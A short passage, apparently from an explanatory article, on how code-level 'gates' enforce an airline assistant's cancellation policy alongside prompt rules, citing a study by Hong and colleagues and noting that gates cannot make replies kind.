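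For most of these rules, the airline still depends on the prompt and on how the model's developer trained it. Hong and colleagues point out that developers can remove a rule from the prompt once a gate enforces it, which may help the model follow the remaining rules. They did not measure this benefit, because they kept the full policy in the prompt throughout their tests. If the cancellation rule stays in the prompt, though, the assistant can tell a customer at the start that a booking is ineligible instead of trying to cancel it and failing.

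When a bereaved customer asks to cancel an ineligible booking, the gate blocks the cancellation and can return an instruction to offer a transfer to a supervisor. The model still has to write the reply, and a gate cannot ensure that the reply is kind.
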